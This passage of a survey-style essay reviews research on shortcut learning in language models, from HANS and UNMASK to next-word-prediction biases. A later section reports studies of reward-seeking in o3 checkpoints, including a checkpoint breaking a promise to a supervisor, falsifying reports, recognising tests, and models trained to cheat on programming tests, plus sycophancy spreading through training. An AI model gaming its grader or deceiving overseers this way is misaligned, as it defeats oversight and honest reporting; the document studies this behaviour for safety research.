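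*Think Twice* (2023) measured how much question-answering models relied on known shortcuts. Larger models with more pretraining mostly relied on them less, with exceptions such as RoBERTa-large on one shortcut. Two models trained on a wide mixture of tasks also differed greatly. Flan-T5's average bias was close to the human level, while T0 was more biased than models fine-tuned on a dataset known to contain the shortcuts.

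Training data statistics can predict failures only when combined with facts about the learner. MNLI's statistics are the same for every model, yet Tu and colleagues found that HANS scores vary widely with pretraining. These facts needn't come from observed failures, because a researcher can measure extractability before fine-tuning the model on the task.

### Searching the training data automatically

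All of these experiments started with a shortcut that the researchers had chosen. UNMASK, the method that Ravuru and Srivastava published in August 2026, tries to find the shortcuts as well. On MNLI it works like this:

1. The language model GPT-4o reads 5,000 sentence pairs in small batches, without their labels, and proposes surface patterns that shouldn't matter for the task. It writes each pattern as a one-line program that returns true or false for any pair. This produced 625 candidates.
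2. Software removes duplicates, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks whether each program matches its description. GPT-4o rewrites the faulty ones. This left 172 patterns.
3. The programs run on the labeled pairs. A pattern survives if it goes with a particular label in 70% of the data and again in the other 30%. The ten patterns with the best combination of strength, frequency and precision go on to the next step.
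4. For each trained model, the method looks at pairs that have the pattern but not the label that usually goes with it. The model should wrongly choose that label more often than it does on pairs without the pattern.
5. GPT-4o edits the pattern out of examples and Qwen3-32B checks the results, as described earlier. The pattern counts as a shortcut if the editing lowers the model's probability for the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average and the drop is statistically significant.

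A human reviewer found that 45 of 50 accepted NLI rewrites kept the correct label. The next table shows six of the ten patterns. The odds ratio compares the odds of the label with and without the pattern, so 1 means no association.

| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Average drop after removal | Confirmed in BERT | Confirmed in RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | Entailment | 3.5 | 15.0 points | Yes | Yes |
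| They share over half the words of the shorter one | Entailment | 3.2 | 13.2 points | Yes | Yes |
| Hypothesis sentence over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.3 | 11.1 points | Yes | Yes |
| Negation in the hypothesis sentence | Contradiction | 2.9 | 7.9 points | Yes | Yes |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none" | Contradiction | 8.1 | 10.1 points | Yes | No |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise; "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis sentence | Contradiction | 10.0 | 7.4 points | No | No |

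The pattern with the strongest association is the only one that failed in both models, and the one with the weakest association passed in both. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a strong association in the data doesn't guarantee that a model uses the pattern. They are probably right, but the last row is poor evidence for this. They had only 27 usable examples of that pattern, and its average drop was larger than that of two patterns that passed in BERT with about 75 examples each. The difference between BERT and RoBERTa is better evidence, because both were trained on the same data and tested on the same rewritten examples.

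They also write that the method "independently rediscovers" the overlap and negation shortcuts. This is too strong for overlap, because they asked GPT-4o for patterns that compare the two sentences, and gave word overlap as an example of something a program can check. GPT-4o's training data probably also included discussions of the shortcuts in MNLI. So the result doesn't show that someone who had never heard of HANS would have suspected overlap.

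The overlap patterns are also much looser than the heuristic behind HANS. Only 39% of the pairs that share more than two words are entailments, compared with a third of all pairs. In Rajaee and colleagues' SNLI results, BERT's bias is by far the strongest when the premise contains every word of the hypothesis. UNMASK correctly identified word overlap as a cue, but it did not identify this condition.

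### Does finding the shortcut help remove it?

Ravuru and Srivastava used the confirmed patterns to retrain BERT. In the method they used for the comparison below, a small model that sees only the patterns makes its own predictions, and BERT learns alongside it. Whatever the patterns already predict, BERT has less reason to learn. They compared UNMASK with three simpler ways of finding patterns:

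| Source of the patterns | HANS | Lexical-overlap conflict cases |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary BERT) | 52.4% ± 1.7 | 9.5% ± 9.8 |
| UNMASK | 63.8% ± 4.1 | 54.3% ± 18.9 |
| Ten words most associated with a label | 60.5% | 40.1% |
| Such words, after UNMASK's statistical checks | 60.5% | 39.6% |
| GPT-4o's proposals without any checks | 60.5% | 39.9% |

The ± values are standard deviations over three training runs. The three simpler methods had only one run each, which makes the comparison weak. UNMASK's individual runs scored 50.9%, 74.7% and 37.4% on the lexical-overlap conflict cases, and the lowest was worse than every simpler method. A variant of the retraining method raised UNMASK's overall score to 65.0% ± 4.4, the largest gain for BERT.

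The third row is the most surprising because a list of single words can't express overlap, yet retraining with one raised accuracy on the overlap conflict cases from 9.5% to about 40%. Retraining to discourage one shortcut can apparently weaken another, so a better HANS score isn't good evidence that the researchers found the heuristic HANS tests.

A model can give some weight to overlap and still follow the grammar in many cases. RoBERTa's answers depended on all the overlap patterns that UNMASK had found, but even without retraining it got 80.5% ± 5.5 of the lexical-overlap conflict cases right. It got only 30.2% ± 6.7 of the subsequence conflict cases right.

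RoBERTa isn't safer than BERT on every task. On the dataset of online comments labeled for toxicity, Ravuru and Srivastava compared accuracy across 16 groups, defined by the identity mentioned and whether the comment was toxic. RoBERTa's accuracy on its worst group was 55.7%, slightly below BERT's 59.0%. RoBERTa's pretraining helped with overlap, but it didn't stop the model from associating certain identities with toxicity.

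They also ran the search on RewardBench2, a dataset of preferred and rejected chatbot answers, without testing any model. In its safety section, the strongest pattern was a refusal phrase in reply to a request for personal information, which appeared only in preferred answers. But refusing may well be the right response to such a request.

### Searching from a model's mistakes

Alavi's method instead starts from failures, comparing examples the model gets wrong or nearly wrong with those it gets right most confidently. It uses a language model to generate hypotheses about what distinguishes the two groups, and tests each one by adding or removing the suspected feature. It then retrains the original model on edited examples.

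The title refers to the arcade game Whac-a-Mole, because removing one shortcut can make another more harmful. Alavi trained a network to recognize land birds and water birds in photographs where both the background and a watermark gave clues. Removing the watermark as a clue lowered accuracy on birds with a misleading background from 91.9% to 86.2%, because the watermark had been helping to offset the misleading background. Removing both clues raised accuracy to about 98%, even on birds where both were misleading.

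For NLI, Alavi applied the method to a BERT trained on MNLI, using Qwen2.5-7B as the language model that reads and rewrites the sentences. The method confirmed mostly differences in style, such as "Complex or indirect phrasing", and the known link between "because" and the neutral label. Lexical overlap never appeared among its candidate heuristics. According to Alavi, this was because neither the language model's comparisons nor the word counts captured how the premise relates to the hypothesis sentence. The result makes the hint in UNMASK's instructions look more important, since both searches used MNLI and only UNMASK's found overlap.

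The errors may have been another obstacle, because they came from 3,000 MNLI pairs that Alavi had kept out of training. At the rate McCoy and colleagues counted, a random sample of that size would contain about two pairs that contradict the overlap heuristic. A shortcut that causes almost no mistakes in the available data is hard to find by examining a model's mistakes.

Negation failed for a different reason. In one run, "no" appeared in 46% of the hypothesis sentences of the contradictions that BERT got right most confidently, but in only 4% of those that were hard for it. The cue was visible in the statistics, but the language model mostly turned such findings into descriptions of style when it combined the evidence into conjectures.

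Alavi also tried skipping the search and training on twelve kinds of rewrite, including ones that add negation or increase overlap. A separate NLI model was used to filter out rewrites that didn't seem to keep the correct label. At most 2.1% of the remaining rewrites were non-entailments with complete overlap, the kind of pair that HANS uses. McCoy and Linzen had conjectured that human annotators would hardly ever write such pairs, and a language model rarely produced them even when told to increase overlap.

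| Training of BERT | HANS | HANS conflict cases |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.0% ± 1.2 | 20.0% ± 2.4 |
| Rewrites chosen from the model's mistakes | 62.8% ± 0.7 | 26.9% ± 1.6 |
| All twelve kinds of rewrite | 64.7% ± 1.3 | 31.7% ± 2.5 |
| Method told about the HANS heuristics beforehand | 69.8% ± 2.2 | 58.5% ± 3.2 |

Using every kind of rewrite worked at least as well as choosing rewrites based on BERT's mistakes. A method that relied on prior knowledge of the shortcut worked much better on the conflict cases, though judging from the two columns, accuracy on the support cases fell from about 98% to 81%. That method used features designed by hand for HANS, so its advantage came from people having already identified the heuristics.

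The ordinary BERT in this table scored 59.0% on HANS, while the one Ravuru and Srivastava trained scored 52.4%. Both groups used the same version of BERT and nearly the same training data, but different training settings. The gap is larger than the improvement from Alavi's rewrites, so the scores of the two methods aren't directly comparable.

### When language models write the training data

Language models can also replace the crowd workers who write NLI datasets. Gururangan and colleagues' conjecture about the writing task still applies, since a model may also write the examples for each label in a routine way.

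For *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) had GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B recreate part of SNLI. BERT-based classifiers given only the hypothesis sentences got between 86% and 96% of the labels right. Gururangan and colleagues had got 67% on the original SNLI, but with a simpler classifier, so the difference doesn't measure exactly how much stronger the cues in the new hypotheses are. The new cues are clearly strong, though. Some recur often, such as "swimming in a pool", which GPT-4 used in more than 10,000 contradictions.

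## Do such conjectures hold for today's large language models?

The lexical-overlap conjecture was about models fine-tuned on MNLI. Most people now prompt a language model instead of fine-tuning it. A prompted model doesn't learn the task from hundreds of thousands of pairs that almost never contradict the heuristic, so the original reason for expecting the heuristic is much weaker. HANS can still show whether a prompted model behaves as if it used the heuristic.

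### HANS without fine-tuning

Mueller, Webson and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly*, showed ten language models eight solved pairs from MNLI followed by a pair from HANS. In a second version, the solved examples included a written analysis, and the model wrote its own analysis before answering. This is called chain-of-thought prompting. Each model answered 300 support cases and 300 conflict cases. These are the results for nine of the ten:

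| Model | Support cases, answer only | Conflict cases, answer only | Support cases, with analysis | Conflict cases, with analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-001) | 56% | 82% | 99% | 2% |
| GPT-3.5 (code-davinci-002) | 92% | 81% | 97% | 59% |
| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-002) | 72% | 91% | 97% | 57% |
| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) | 97% | 70% | 100% | 48% |
| GPT-4 | 97% | 64% | 97% | 58% |
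| PaLM | 98% | 60% | 99% | 55% |
| Flan-PaLM | 100% | 39% | 100% | 46% |
| Llama 2 | 94% | 68% | 98% | 51% |
| CodeLlama | 89% | 69% | 68% | 79% |

When asked only for an answer, all of these models did far better on the conflict cases than the BERT in the HANS paper, which got at most 16% for any heuristic. But most of them still favored "entailment". The crowd workers who took HANS scored about 76% on both entailments and non-entailments. GPT-4 scored much higher than they did on entailments but lower on non-entailments, a difference that is hard to explain by confusing sentences alone.

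GPT-3's accuracy on the conflict cases, where the heuristic gives the wrong answer, fell from 82% to 2% when it had to write an analysis. The weights were the same both times, so it makes little sense to ask whether a prompted model uses the heuristic without specifying the prompt. When it had to write an analysis, GPT-3 may also have just answered "entailment" to everything rather than used the heuristic.

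Mueller and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought prompting can make models rely more on the heuristics. The evidence for this is good in the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models in the table and in Llama 2. For GPT-4 and PaLM, the drops of 6 and 5 points could be due to chance, and Flan-PaLM and CodeLlama improved on the conflict cases. The tenth model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, scored 8% and 9% with chain-of-thought prompting, which suggests that it usually failed to give a usable label. All ten models imitated a style of analysis shown in the prompt, so the result may not apply to newer models trained to reason.

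The same researchers also tested the models on turning statements into questions. The solved examples fit both the correct rule and the shortcut of moving the first auxiliary verb to the front. For "My zebras that have admired the newt haven't observed the peacocks", the shortcut moves "have" instead of "haven't". Models pretrained on a lot of computer code tended to do better, and size explained less of the variation than code did. On HANS, however, code gave no clear advantage.

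GPT-4o, released in 2024, doesn't seem to have done much better than GPT-4, whose average in the table above is about 81%, though the prompts differed. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, GPT-4o scored 82% on HANS and 91% on MNLI without any solved examples, while a BERT fine-tuned on MNLI scored 52% on HANS. GPT-4o's HANS score means that it got at least 64% of the conflict cases right, even if it got every support case right.

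The study also added graphs of each sentence's meaning to GPT-4o's prompt. The graphs made the model answer "non-entailment" more often, which raised its HANS score to 87% but lowered its MNLI score to 75%. A better HANS score can therefore come with worse performance on the task.

### Fine-tuned models still fail

The old result still holds for the kind of model originally tested. In *Beyond Accuracy: Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Generalization in NLI Models*, Delbari and Pilehvar (2025) fine-tuned three small models on MNLI five times each. All three got over 97% of the HANS support cases right. On the conflict cases, DistilBERT (a compressed version of BERT) averaged 9.6%, BERT 32.4% and RoBERTa 50.1%.

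They argue that these scores underestimate what the models have learned. A simple linear classifier, given only the model's internal representation of a pair, could separate the HANS entailments from the non-entailments with 91% to 96% accuracy. With shuffled labels, such a classifier reached about 56%. In their view, the representation contains the information needed to tell the two apart, but the final layer, which assigns the label, sets the boundary between them in the wrong place.

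This fits the conclusion of Min and colleagues that BERT had learned the grammar but hadn't connected it to the task. But the evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest. HANS has thirty kinds of sentence pair, and all pairs of the same kind have the same label. A classifier trained on HANS could therefore do well by recognizing the kinds, without any information about whether one sentence follows from the other.

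### Have the models already seen the test?

McCoy and colleagues published HANS in 2019, so the web text used to train later language models could include its test sentences, their labels, or papers that explain how the test works. Mueller and colleagues couldn't rule out the same problem for their own grammar tests. When they asked the GPT models, the replies didn't report any exposure to the data. Google's Bard, which they didn't test, replied that it had seen datasets like HANS. Models' answers about their own training data are unreliable, so neither result is good evidence.

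Exposure would most likely raise scores, so it can't easily explain the remaining failures. If GPT-4 had memorized the labels, it wouldn't have missed over a third of the conflict cases. But exposure makes a high score hard to interpret. A new model that got 99% on HANS might have overcome the heuristic, or might only recognize its sentences about lawyers and actors. New test items would help distinguish these possibilities, especially items with constructions that HANS doesn't contain.

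Bowman's warning about citing old failures applies here, since GPT-4 and GPT-4o are far behind the models of late 2026. Their scores show that prompting didn't immediately remove the overlap bias, but they don't establish that current models have it. Large language models do still use some shortcuts, as Li and colleagues found in 2026 with their question about driving to the car wash.

### A conjecture from next-word prediction

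The overlap conjecture depended on one dataset. For a general-purpose language model, the more natural place to look is the objective it spent most of its training on, which is predicting the next word of Internet text. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, tried to derive a model's weaknesses from that objective. (Autoregression is another name for next-word prediction, and the first author is the Thomas McCoy who led the work on HANS.)

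The researchers borrow the approach from biology and cognitive science, which explain an animal's abilities by the problems it had to solve. Clark's nutcrackers live on thousands of buried seeds, so one would expect them to remember places better than scrub jays, which depend less on buried food, and they do. For a language model, the researchers consider the training task, the training text and the architecture.

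A next-word predictor has to learn which texts are common. McCoy, Yao and colleagues therefore predicted that a model would still be influenced by this when the task has one correct answer and frequency shouldn't matter:

- It should do better on common tasks than on rare ones of equal difficulty.
- It should do better when the correct answer is a probable piece of text.
- It should sometimes do better when the input is probable, but this effect should be smaller.

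Bayes' rule shows why the answer's probability might matter. Suppose a model has to decode a sentence written in a cipher:

p(answer | coded text) ∝ p(coded text | answer) × p(answer)

For a perfect decoder, the first factor on the right would be zero for every wrong answer, so p(answer) would make no difference. But if the model is unsure about some of the letters, several answers remain possible, and the most common sentence has an advantage. The effect should therefore shrink as models get better at the task.

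### What GPT-4 got wrong

The researchers tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, including ciphers, Pig Latin, acronyms, counting and reversing the order of words. They needed tasks on which the models made at least some mistakes, because otherwise there would be no differences to measure. These are some of the results for GPT-4:

| What the researchers varied | Task | Accuracy, high probability | Accuracy, low probability |
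|---|---|---|---|
| The task | Translating into a common or a rare variant of Pig Latin | 42% | 23% |
| The correct answer | Decoding a simple cipher | 51% | 13% |
| The correct answer | Reversing a sequence of words | 97% | 53% |
| The input | Encoding a sentence in a simple cipher | 21% | 11% |

Some individual mistakes fit the explanation well. The cipher that shifts every letter by 13 places is over 100 times more common online than the one that shifts by 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from the 13-place cipher, but its answer for the 12-place version was "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet", which is an ordinary sentence with the wrong words. When given 29 letters to count, it answered 30, which is a more common number in text. It could also multiply by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but it could not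 multiply by 7/5 and add 31.

This design resembles HANS. A bias toward probable text helps when the correct answer is probable and hurts when it is improbable. Unlike HANS, the conjecture usually predicts only a change in accuracy, not a particular wrong answer.

Some of the gaps may have other causes. People also find an ordinary sentence easier to remember and rearrange than a jumble of words, even though they aren't trained on next-word prediction. The comparison between two ciphers, or two linear functions, is more convincing, because the two tasks take the same steps and differ much only in how often they appear in the training text.

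### Did the predictions come first?

McCoy, Yao and colleagues present the three predictions as consequences of the training task, rather than as explanations for failures they had already noticed, and the experiments as tests of those predictions. This makes theirs one of the clearest environment-first conjectures so far, although they may have developed the ideas in a different order from the one in the paper.

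Their full list has eleven effects, and the other eight are less clearly predictions. They added two, the lack of a body and sensitivity to wording, based on further experiments. The remaining six come from a review of earlier work and include memorized text, social biases and trouble with how the software splits words into pieces. For these six, next-word prediction mainly explains failures that others had already found.

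As with HANS, the scores don't measure how often a model fails in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately tested the models in unusual situations. But they chose those situations by reasoning about the training task, not by collecting GPT-4's mistakes.

A bigger problem with applying the argument today is that it leaves out all training after next-word prediction. The researchers knew that developers also train models to follow instructions, but set this aside because that phase was much shorter. Since then, developers have added a great deal of reinforcement learning.

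In 2024, the same five researchers published a follow-up on o1, a model that OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering. It did much better than the earlier models in many cases. The largest improvements were on rare variants of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word, so the effect of task frequency shrank the most. But o1 still did better and needed less reasoning when the text was probable. The additional training had weakened the effects predicted from the original objective but had not removed them.

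### A shortcut that training can't mark as wrong

Another conjecture concerns reinforcement learning, where the reward often comes from an automated grader. Developers want the model to do the task well, but it could instead learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. Researchers call this reward-seeking.

Training can discourage the word-overlap heuristic with pairs on which it gives the wrong answer. This doesn't work for reward-seeking if the model predicts the grader correctly, because the model then gets a high score on every training example, including those where the grader is mistaken. In the earlier notation, the grader's score replaces the correct answer *y*(*x*), so training contains no conflict cases for such a model.

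Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, therefore had to create the conflict after training. Simply stating in the prompt that the grader favors one thing and the user another didn't work reliably, because models sometimes recognized the test. GPT-5.5, for example, treated such a contrast as a test and wrote the code the user would prefer.

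The researchers instead changed what the models had learned about the grader. They fine-tuned a model on thousands of made-up articles, memos and manuals describing a world in which, for example, OpenAI's grader rewards double quotes in computer code and OpenAI's leadership wants single quotes. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the quote styles swapped. The documents described only what the grader rewards and what leadership wants, never how AI models behave, so the models couldn't simply imitate behavior they had read about.

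The measure is the difference between the two copies. If R is the share of programs that use double quotes, then:

gap = R(grader wants double, leadership wants single) − R(grader wants single, leadership wants double)

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference over the opposing party's. The test needs an opposing party because, in early trials with only one party, models that had learned the grader's preference often attributed it to everyone else too. A model might then have used double quotes to suit the user rather than the grader.

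### Results from OpenAI's o3

Højmark and colleagues applied this to four checkpoints, or saved stages, of a training run for OpenAI's o3. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training, so none of the checkpoints is the o3 that the public used. They used three features of coding style and four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, an invented European law. Testing every pair of parties in both directions for each feature took 36 fine-tuned models per checkpoint.

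The gap in the grader's favor, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest, whichever party it was compared with. The gaps between the other parties changed much less. This is the best evidence that the later checkpoints weren't just learning the documents more thoroughly, since that should have affected all the pairs. The increase was clear on short programming problems but mixed on longer, more realistic ones.

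The researchers then replaced coding style with honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain tool, but it can't complete the task without the tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task completed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
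| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

For most comparisons, the researchers use log-odds, log [R / (1 − R)], because percentages near 0 or 100 can't get much closer to those limits. On that scale, the gap grew from about 0.7 to about 4.2.

The late checkpoint broke its promise about 87% of the time even before it had seen any of the documents, so they didn't teach it to be dishonest. Learning that the grader rewards honesty did change its behavior. The result is still worrying because it suggests that the late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it expected the grader to reward. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar pattern.

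### Can the measure be trusted?

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They had trained one version to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership. On short programming problems, the method identified the right party every time. But on the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favored the grader.

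They attribute this to that version's training, partly because the original gpt-oss-120b already leaned toward the grader. This is plausible, but a measure biased toward the grader would give the same result. Such a bias would matter less for the o3 trend, because a constant bias can't make the gap grow.

A further check used models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to cheat on programming tests. This training raised the average gap on one coding feature from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, notes that these results match Redwood's impression of how thoroughly each model had learned to cheat.

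In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) replicated the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. This counts against the idea that any reinforcement learning of this kind will produce measurable reward-seeking, but it doesn't contradict the findings on o3, which may have had more or different training.

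The conjecture predates these experiments. Several writers had argued from the nature of reinforcement learning that tracking the grader would help a model score well under almost any reward. The team had also seen earlier checkpoints of o3 reason openly about how to get a high score. They therefore already had reason to suspect this tendency, and their test measured it more carefully.

### Predicting which traits will spread

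Reward-seeking is one of many habits that training might strengthen without anyone intending it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe how this happens with an equation from evolutionary biology. Each answer *a* to a prompt *x* gets a score *s* for some trait, such as flattery, and T is the model's average score. A training step multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor ω. The change in the average is then:

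ΔT = Cov(ω, *s*) + E[ω Δ*s*]

The second term covers traits whose score can change while the answer stays the same, such as a pattern inside the network. It is zero for a trait visible in the answer itself, which leaves only the covariance. The covariance is positive if training favors answers that have the trait, for whatever reason.

Suppose 20% of a model's answers flatter the user, and a training step makes those answers 1.5 times as likely on average. The covariance is 0.2 × 1.5 − 0.2 = 0.1, so the share rises to 30%. This can happen even if the grader doesn't reward flattery itself, as long as flattering answers tend to be better in some way that the grader does reward.

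The researchers tested this on a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, with multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt mentioned an answer that someone had suggested. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct, and they varied how often the suggestion was right. When it was right at least half the time, the trained models followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test.

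This is a shortcut in the same sense as word overlap, but conflict cases weren't rare. When the suggestions were right half the time, half of the training questions contradicted the shortcut. The model adopted it anyway, probably because it couldn't do the arithmetic reliably, and following a suggestion that is right 50% of the time beats guessing among four options, which is right 25% of the time. Whether a model learns a shortcut therefore depends on both the number of conflict cases and how well the model could do without the shortcut, much as extractability mattered for fine-tuned models.

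The equation closely tracked the measured change, but it accounts for a change that has already happened, because the researchers calculated ω by comparing the model's probabilities before and after each training step. Forecasting with it would require estimating in advance which answers training will favor.

Van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues (2026) have a similar aim in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, separates the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and they tested it on several reinforcement learning setups. It also predicts that, with the same computing power, a more varied training environment will favor strategies that work everywhere, such as reward-seeking.

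Suppose a model is trained for 1,000 rounds, split evenly among 10 kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind can be rewarded in 100 rounds, while the general strategy of working out what the grader scores highly can be rewarded in all 1,000. With 100 kinds of task, each narrow trick can be rewarded in only 10 rounds, but the number for the general strategy is still 1,000.

*Physics of RL* presents a toy mathematical model of the same idea. In the model, enough variety can make reward-seeking dominate by the end of training even if it is very rare at the start. The rarer it is at the start, the more variety this takes, and the boundary is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot. A toy model can show that the argument is consistent, but not that real training works this way.

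The o3 results can't show whether the forecast is right either, because the later checkpoints had more training, whereas the forecast is about the same amount of training on more varied tasks. A direct test would train two copies of a model for equally long, one on a few kinds of task and the other on many, and then compare how far each favors what the grader rewards.

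## How often did the conjectures come from the training environment, and how often from failures already seen?

Some of the researchers described so far based their conjectures on a model's training, and others started from its wrong answers. How many fall in each group depends on how far back one traces each conjecture.

### What the surveys counted

*Beyond Leaderboards* (Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro, 2020), the most likely place for a published count, doesn't record what first led researchers to suspect each problem. It surveys 69 papers about weaknesses in NLI and reading-comprehension datasets and models, and sorts them by method, such as hiding part of the input, searching the data for cues or stress-testing a model. Belinkov and Glass don't record what prompted the suspicions either. They sort challenge sets by task, linguistic phenomenon, language, size, construction and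 form of evaluation.

Schlegel and colleagues write in their survey that researchers who find cues in a dataset "usually" go on to test models on a balanced set in which those cues no longer predict the answer. This describes only what follows a search of the data, and many tests don't begin with one, so it doesn't show that most conjectures came from the training environment. For MNLI, the survey lists six papers with stress tests and seven that searched the data for cues, and only the HANS paper and one other are on both lists. The lists are rough, however. Gururangan and colleagues tested full NLI models on the pairs that their premise-blind classifier had missed, and the survey doesn't list this as a test.

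The survey also suggests that the task affects where conjectures come from. Each NLI example has two sentences and one of three labels, so it is easy to count how often a word occurs with each label. In reading comprehension, the answer can be almost any stretch of a paragraph, so it is hard to say what would count as a cue. Schlegel and colleagues found only one paper that reported misleading correlations in reading-comprehension data, and its dataset was multiple-choice, with four options per question.

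For 36 of the 75 datasets in the survey, there was no published information about possible cues. Checks for cues were becoming more common, with three of the papers that introduced datasets in 2018 reporting them and seven in 2019.

### Nine more test sets

Most of the tests in earlier sections are for NLI, so this count also includes nine other well-known tests for some variety. Two of them test conjectures reached in ways not yet described.

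One source of conjectures is linguistic theory. *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016) studied whether an LSTM, a network that reads words in order, could choose the right verb form after a phrase like "The keys to the cabinet". The correct verb is "are", but a model that matches the verb to the most recent noun would choose "is". The researchers conjectured that an LSTM might do this because of what they knew about grammar, because people make mistakes with such sentences, and because a network that reads in order could easily learn to use the most recent noun. They hadn't seen a model make the error, and they didn't start from statistics about the training text.

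The conjecture was mostly wrong for the main network, which was trained specifically to predict whether the verb is singular or plural. The shortcut fails every time the last noun before the verb differs in number from the subject, but the network got only 5% to 7% of those cases wrong. With four misleading nouns in between, it got only 17.6% wrong. A network trained just to predict the next word did much worse, and fell below chance on the harder sentences.

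*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) started from an argument by Weissenborn and colleagues that a system could answer many questions in the SQuAD dataset by looking for an answer of the right type near words from the question. A system that had learned to do this should be misled by a sentence that repeats the question's words but is about something else.

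A program wrote such sentences by changing some words in the question, inventing an answer of the same type as the real one, and combining the two into a statement. The question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" became "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Crowd workers then corrected the grammar, and other workers removed any sentence that contradicted the right answer. Adding one of these sentences to the end of each paragraph lowered the average F1 score of sixteen systems from 75.4 to 36.4. People's scores fell only from 92.6 to 89.2 when the added sentence was chosen at random.

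The other seven tests are these:

- Glockner and colleagues (2018) took sentences from SNLI and replaced single words, for example with a synonym or an opposite. According to Belinkov and Glass, they then checked the results by hand.
- PAWS (2019), the high-overlap set that came up with AdaTest, includes pairs such as "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York".
- Niven and Kao (2019) used a dataset in which a model picks the statement that backs up an argument. They measured how often single words gave away the answer, then added a mirrored version of each example so that those words no longer helped.
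- Kavumba and colleagues (2019) made a similar test for COPA, the commonsense dataset on which the style classifier of Schwartz and colleagues had scored barely above chance. COPA contained giveaway words after all.
- WinoBias (2018) tests systems that work out whom a pronoun refers to. It compares sentences in which a person's gender fits the stereotype for their job with sentences in which it doesn't.
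- Agrawal and colleagues (2016) analyzed systems that answer questions about images. Gururangan and colleagues cite this work as evidence that such systems exploit biases in their dataset.
- Geirhos and colleagues (2018) made pictures that combine the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Standard image networks mostly went by texture, while people went by shape.

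The count below excludes these seven. Brief descriptions in surveys and related papers explain how researchers built a test, but rarely what made them suspect the model.

### Thirteen tests, counted twice

The other thirteen tests are a hand-picked sample. In the table, "environment" means environment-first, "failures" means failure-first, and "theory" covers grammar and the model's architecture. Poliak et al. and Schwartz et al. would count as "environment", but they aren't in the table because they trained classifiers on part of the input instead of building a test set.

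The "stated" column gives the main reason each paper offers for its conjecture. The "traced" column shows whether the paper also cites earlier work in which models showed the same weakness.

| Test | Suspected shortcut | Stated source | Traced source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linzen and colleagues | Agree with the most recent noun | Theory | Theory |
| Jia and Liang | Match keywords and answer type | Environment | Environment |
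| Gururangan and colleagues | Rely on words that give away the label | Environment | Environment |
| Dasgupta and colleagues | Word overlap, opposites, negation | Failures | Failures |
| Naik and colleagues | Word overlap, negation and others | Failures | Failures |
| McCoy and Linzen | Subsequences, then negation | Mixed | Mixed |
| HANS | Overlap, subsequences, constituents | Environment | Mixed |
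| Kaushik and colleagues | None named | None | None |
| CheckList | None named | None | None |
| Contrast sets | None named | None | None |
| HateCheck | React to keywords and ignore context | Failures | Failures |
| *Embers of Autoregression* | Favor probable text | Environment | Environment |
| Højmark and colleagues | Do what the grader rewards | Mixed | Mixed |

Going by their stated sources, four conjectures came from the training environment, three from failures already seen, two from both, and one from theory. Three tests had no named conjecture. After tracing where the conjectures came from, the counts are three from the environment, three from failures, and three from both. The counts for theory and for tests with no named conjecture stay the same.

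HANS is mixed, and it is the only test whose classification depends on which passages of the paper are read. Its best-known heuristic, overlap, is failure-first, because McCoy and colleagues credit it to Dasgupta and colleagues and Naik and colleagues, and later say they follow the "proof-of-concept work" of Dasgupta and colleagues. The subsequence heuristic came from the pilot study. The passage with the MNLI counts, read alone, would make the paper look environment-first.

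Several other entries are debatable:

- Jia and Liang developed their method on four systems, so they could see those systems' errors while they were still working on it. A stricter count would call this mixed.
- Naik and colleagues point out that researchers had long suspected some of their categories of being hard for NLI systems, and cite work from as early as 2006. Reading 100 errors may have confirmed these suspicions more than it created them.
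- Some of HateCheck's tests cover recognized kinds of hate speech, not known failures.
- *Embers of Autoregression* counts as "environment" only for its three predictions, not for the other effects on its list.

The seven tests left out could put either route ahead. If all seven had named conjectures and took the same route, whether environment-first or failure-first, that route would account for ten of the seventeen named conjectures. The count shows that both routes are common and that researchers often combine them, but not which route is more common.

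### What distorts the count

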